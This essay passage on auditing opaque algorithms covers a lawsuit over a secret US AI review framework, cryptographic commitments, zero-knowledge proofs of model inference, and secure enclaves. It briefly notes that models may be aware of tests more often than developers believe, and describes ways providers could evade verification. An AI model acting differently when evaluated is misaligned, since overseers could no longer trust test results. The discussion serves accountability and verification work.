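Documents can be informative. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed, lists among its limitations that models may be aware of tests more often than Anthropic believes. An outsider couldn't have learned this from code. But SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to routinely check such documents against the models they describe.

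### Who checks the auditor?

If nobody outside can see how an auditor works, the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company. This may be an improvement, since the auditor isn't selling the product. But the public still can't tell whether the audit was thorough, or whether the auditor favours some companies over others.

A US lawsuit illustrates this objection. In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a framework for reviewing certain advanced AI models before release, which it calls voluntary and has described only in general terms. On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act to find out what the framework contained, which companies were taking part and what law authorised it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's view that the executive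 branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress or the public. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group's description of a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

The government soon handed over 132 pages, but they apparently revealed little. Marcus (2026) gave *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* the subtitle "Very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October, despite an agreement in September, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found.

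Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of withheld records. They are the seven-page framework, a draft executive order and 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government's grounds for withholding them include national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential communications. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by early November.

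Protect Democracy is asking for the rules of the review, who takes part and what authorises it, not for anyone's source code or weights. The government has a plausible case for withholding the names of trusted partners, which it says come from companies' confidential customer lists. Its case for withholding the whole framework is harder to assess from outside. Some details of the tests might help a company game them, but companies under review presumably already know what the framework requires, so withholding it mainly prevents everyone else from seeing it.

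Companies can distrust auditors too. In July 2025 X refused to give French prosecutors access to its recommendation algorithm, partly because it expected the examiners to include an expert it considered hostile to the platform. Companies have an interest in rejecting critical experts, but a published rule for choosing examiners would make such objections easier to judge.

An auditor can publish findings without revealing a company's secrets. The board that supervised the Huawei centre published a report almost every year, and readers learned about the 70 copies of OpenSSL, and that the engineers couldn't match the code to the products, without seeing Huawei's code. Casper and colleagues likewise want auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used. If an auditor reports that she had black-box access, sent 30,000 random claims and found no failures, competitors get nothing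 to copy, and readers can work out what she could have missed.

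## Proving properties of a system without revealing it

The public has to trust the auditor when it relies on an audit report. For some claims about a program, the owner can remove the need for trust by publishing a mathematical proof that anyone can check, while keeping the program secret. Kroll and colleagues argue that source code is often insufficient for accountability, and that it is often unnecessary if the builders design the system from the start to produce evidence about what it does.

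They begin with a modest goal, procedural regularity, which means that an agency applies the same announced rule in every case. It has four parts:

- The agency uses one rule for all the decisions.
- It fixes the rule before it knows whom the decisions will affect.
- Someone who has the rule and the facts of a case can reproduce the decision.
- If the rule involves chance, no interested party controls the random choices.

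The agency may still keep the content of the announced rule secret, as a tax office does with its audit criteria. In that case, it announces the rule in sealed form.

### Sealing a program

Suppose the heating agency wants to keep its fraud-scoring program secret, but also wants to show that it doesn't adjust the program to catch particular people. Before the year's claims arrive, it chooses a long random number r and publishes

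c = H(program, r)

H is a hash function, which produces the kind of fingerprint that Nevada's inspectors take from slot machines. The result, c, is a cryptographic commitment. The agency can't feasibly find a different program and number that give the same c, so it can't change the program unnoticed. If a court later orders the agency to hand over the program and r, the court's expert can recalculate c and compare it with the published value.

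The random number r keeps outsiders from guessing the committed value. If the agency committed to a claimant's income of $1,620 by publishing H(1620), anyone could hash every whole-dollar amount up to $10,000 in under a second and see which one matched. With r included, they would have to guess r as well.

A commitment alone doesn't stop the agency from committing to one program and running another, or from publishing a meaningless string that it can never open. A court could punish the agency and assume the worst about the missing program, but only after someone complained. Kroll and colleagues would prefer that the agency prove, with each decision, that it used the program it had committed to.

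### Proving without showing

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Teachers of cryptography often explain the idea with two balls, one red and one green, and a man who can't tell those colours apart. A woman tells him that the balls differ. He holds them behind his back, switches them or doesn't, and shows them to her again, and she says whether he switched them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

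For a benefits decision, the agency publishes three commitments: A to its program, B to the claimant's data and C to the decision. A proof then shows that the program in A, applied to the data in B, gives the decision in C. If every claimant's proof refers to the same A, the agency has used the same program for all of them.

To prove something about a calculation, the agency first has to turn each step into equations over whole numbers. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, show how to do this for division. To prove that q is n divided by d, rounded to the nearest whole number, the prover supplies a number s for which

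2n + d = 2d·q + s, where s is at least 0 and less than 2d

If n is 17 and d is 5, the correct answer is 3, because 39 = 30 + 9 and 9 is less than 10. A prover who claimed the answer was 4 would need s to be −1, which the rule forbids.

A large program produces billions of such equations, and checking them one by one would take as long as running the program. The prover therefore encodes them in polynomials, so that a false step produces a different polynomial from the correct one. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If the checker compares them at a point picked at random from 2^64 possibilities, a false claim passes about once in 18 trillion attempts. The checker can therefore verify in milliseconds a proof that took minutes to make.

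### Fair random choices

An official could rig a lottery by running the program repeatedly until his cousin wins. He can't do this if the program calculates all its random choices from one starting number, called a seed, that he doesn't control. Anyone who has the seed can also rerun the lottery and get the same winners.

Parties who distrust each other can choose the seed together. Suppose a government department, a charity and a newspaper each pick a number from 0 to 999 and publish a commitment to it. Once all three commitments are public, they reveal their numbers, 412, 905 and 77. These add up to 1,394, and the last three digits, 394, become the seed. If at least one party picked at random, theseed is random, whatever the other two did. Without the commitments, the last party to reveal its number could choose one that gave the total it wanted. Even with them, that party could refuse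 to reveal its number if it disliked the total, so the parties need a rule for that case.

### Redesigning the visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues apply these tools to the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department offers 50,000 immigrant visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. The department sorts applicants into six regions, puts each region's applicants in random order and takes the winners from the top. Some applicants suspect favouritism, and winners can face reprisals from people who think the visa was a reward for secretly helping the US.

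Publishing the code wouldn't settle these suspicions. The program takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody can repeat a draw. Publishing the list of applicants would violate their privacy. The redesign works roughly like this:

| Stage | What the department and others do | What an applicant can check |
|---|---|---|
| Long before applications open | The department publishes a commitment to its source code in the government's official journal, and fixes a random number of its own | That the commitment predates her application |
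| Applications | She sends her details, perhaps with a PIN she has made up | – |
| After the deadline | The department publishes commitments to all the applicants' data | That her entry is included, if the department gives her the key to it |
| The draw | Outside organisations help generate a random number in public, and the department combines it with its own number and details of each entry | That the public number is the one the department used |
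| Results | The department announces the winners and publishes a zero-knowledge proof | That the committed code and data, with that seed, give the announced result |
| Afterwards, if someone objects | A court or auditor opens the commitments | Whether the auditor found that the code follows the statute |

Few applicants would do the mathematics themselves, but they could run a checking program or ask a charity to run it for them. The statute already sets out the rule, so the code doesn't need to be secret here, and the proof mainly protects the applicants' data.

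This design would not have prevented the lottery's best-known failure. In 2011 the department cancelled the results of the 2012 lottery because a programming error had caused about 90% of the winners to come from people who applied in the first two days. If the department had committed to that faulty program, it could have produced a valid proof that it had run that program. Kroll and colleagues still want an oversight body to check the source code against the statute. Under their design, only a few people need to read the code, and they can be sure they are reading the version that ran. Huawei's British reviewers struggled for years to confirm that about the code they reviewed.

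The department could also invent applicants and give their places to anyone it liked. The proof would show that the program treated every entry correctly, but not that every entry belonged to a real person. Kroll and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from secure voting systems to prevent this.

### From lotteries to neural networks

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built ZkAudit, which extends the approach to machine-learning models. A company publishes cryptographic commitments to its training data and weights, along with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. Outsiders can then ask the company to run a test, such as whether the training data contains their photographs, and the company returns the answer with a proof.

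The tests were affordable. Checking a flower classifier's training images for copied work cost $108, about ten cents an image. Testing whether a film recommender had suppressed a particular film cost $0.42 for an estimate within 5 percentage points and $10.59 for one within 1 point. The most expensive test, of how different training would have changed the recommendations, required proving the training twice and cost $8,456. But these models were tiny by current standards. The image classifiers had at most a few million weights, and proving one training step on a single image took up to 328 seconds. The company also had to reveal the model's architecture, though not its weights.

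South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) use similar proofs to show that a model with hidden weights reaches a stated accuracy or fairness score. This would help with the proposal to publish error rates while keeping code secret, because a lender could no longer make up its figures. The lender could still pick easy test cases, so someone else should choose them.

Until recently, proving what a large language model had computed was slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model's weights and prove that they produced a given reply, without revealing them. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which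 has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word). The only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (Constantin, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, 2026). FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one high-end chip, and checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor (Pogorelec, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026).

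Proving that a reply came from the claimed model still takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as producing the reply, so proving every reply would be impractical. A provider could instead prove one reply in 1,000, which would add about 7% to 9% to its computing. Someone else would have to pick those replies at random after the provider had committed to all of its replies. If the provider had secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of them, about 300 proofs would have a 95% chance of exposing it.

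*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves longer passages but doesn't hide the weights. The system proved 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. Because each proof gives away a little information, about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are public, or auditors who are allowed to see them.

### How far this is from the largest models

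FlashProve's test model dates from April 2025, and the leading companies don't disclose how large their current models are. Model size may no longer be the main obstacle, though. Solberg points out that FlashProve works on passages of 1,024 tokens, while an agent's record of a single task can be far longer. By default, each proof checks only one token, the one with the highest predicted probability of coming next. FlashProve also doesn't check the random sampling normally used to choose between likely words.

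Proofs also need exact whole numbers, while companies run their models on rounded decimals, and the results can vary slightly with the chip's workload. Both systems therefore apply their proofs to a whole-number version of the model. On one standard text, Sable's version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Its versions of two other models scored within 2 percentage points of the originals on general knowledge and arithmetic tests, so a whole-number version isn't necessarily much worse. But because it is a different model, a provider has to serve it to customers for the proof to cover the model they used.

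*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by checking random parts of the original calculation and allowing for rounding errors. This weakens the guarantee. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation and still pass every time. The main demonstration took 450 seconds on a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

Proofs of training are much less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested models with up to 13 billion weights, and a challenge covering 512 tokens took 130.6 seconds on the largest. Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens. At the speed measured for the largest model, one machine would need about 80,000 years to cover 10 trillion tokens, so any practical proof has to rely on samples. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), Confidential-PROFITT can already prove that a company followed a fairness rule when training decision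 trees, which are far simpler models.

### Secure enclaves

A cheaper option is to trust a chip. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs a program separately from everything else on the machine, including the owner's other software. An audit inside one could go like this:

1. The auditor and the company agree on the tests and publish a hash of the test program.
2. The company sends the enclave its encrypted weights, and the auditor sends her encrypted questions. Neither sees what the other has sent.
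3. The enclave runs the tests.
4. It signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model and the test program, using a key that depends on one the chip's maker put there.
5. Anyone can check the signature with the maker's public key.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a trial in which an enclave ran three safety benchmarks on a language model. Copying a model into the enclave took at most two minutes. A version of the model compressed to four bits per weight scored slightly lower than the original, so the auditor has to make sure the tested version is the one the public will use.

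The main attraction of enclaves is speed. When researchers at the company Phala tested Nvidia's H100 chip in its protected mode in 2024, most typical language-model queries ran less than 7% slower. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits where the parties will trust only cryptography, and enclaves where they will also trust the hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) chose enclaves for a system that helps to judge grant applications, partly because proofs for models with tens of billions of weights still seemed impractical in April 2026. Sable and FlashProve made such proofs seem practical within seven months.

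Song objects that enclaves require trust in the chip maker's keys and software, and that not every AI chip supports them. A worse problem is that the company under audit often owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix showed that a device costing under $1,000, connected to a server's memory, could extract secret keys from the latest Intel and AMD enclaves, which would let someone forge the signed statements. An audit that relies on an enclave therefore needs someone other than the company to guard the computer, or at least inspect it for such devices.

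### The checker's code

Zero-knowledge proofs don't completely remove the need to read code, because a faulty checking program might accept false proofs. For example, outsiders had to read the published code of Scytl's voting system to discover that someone could forge its proofs. Anyone who asks the public to rely on such proofs should at least publish the program that checks them. This asks much less of a company than publishing its product, because the checker contains none of the model's secrets.

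Anthropic published FlashProve's code, along with machine-checked proofs of its main security guarantees. But Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that its paper, the proofs and the running code all describe exactly the same system, so people still have to compare them.

### What a proof could have settled

The cases that tested the argument for disclosure also show where these tools would have helped.

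| Case | What a commitment or proof could have established | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's crash in Tempe | That nobody had edited the car's log, if the car had sent out a commitment as it drove | Whether delaying the brakes was a reasonable design |
| Tesla's crash in Key Largo | That the crash data existed, if a regulator had received a commitment to it that night | Who was to blame |
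| BOSCO | That the ministry used the same program for every applicant | Whether the program followed the law |
| TrueAllele in *Pickett* | Which version produced the ratio | Whether its assumptions about DNA were right |
| X's published algorithm | That X's servers ran the published ranking model on a given post | Whether the ranking was fair |

BOSCO is the clearest warning that a system can apply its rules consistently and still be wrong. Its program seems to have applied the same mistaken rule to every widow in the same position, which is what procedural regularity requires. A valid proof might even have made the error harder to challenge, since the ministry could have told judges that each refusal had been mathematically confirmed.

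A proof can cover properties other than regularity, but only if someone specifies them first. New York City could have tried to prove that its DNA program never dropped a location from the calculation, and failing would have exposed the fault. But no one outside the laboratory knew to ask for this proof until the defence's expert read the code. Fairness is even harder to specify, because people disagree about what it means.

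A proof also doesn't show that the information used was true. If a tax database gives the heating agency last year's income, the agency can still prove that it did the calculation correctly, even though the answer is wrong. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit doesn't protect against someone who tampers with the training data before the company commits to it, and Song likewise doesn't claim to cover false results from the outside tools that a model consults.

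All of this has to be in place before anything goes wrong. After the crash in *Bookout*, Toyota could not have committed to a record that its car had never made. Committing to logs takes few enough resources that makers of cars and agents could start now, but someone must also require them to keep the logs, since a hash is useless once the file it was computed from is gone.

These proofs may be most useful when a program's owner won't publish it for fear that people will game it, as with the current fraud-scoring model of CNAF, the French benefits agency. CNAF could commit to the model and prove that it scores every family by the same formula, and that a family's score wouldn't change if its neighbourhood or a parent's disability were different. If CNAF couldn't prove that, families would learn something important without seeing any code. They would know to ask about disability because La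 Quadrature du Net published the older code.
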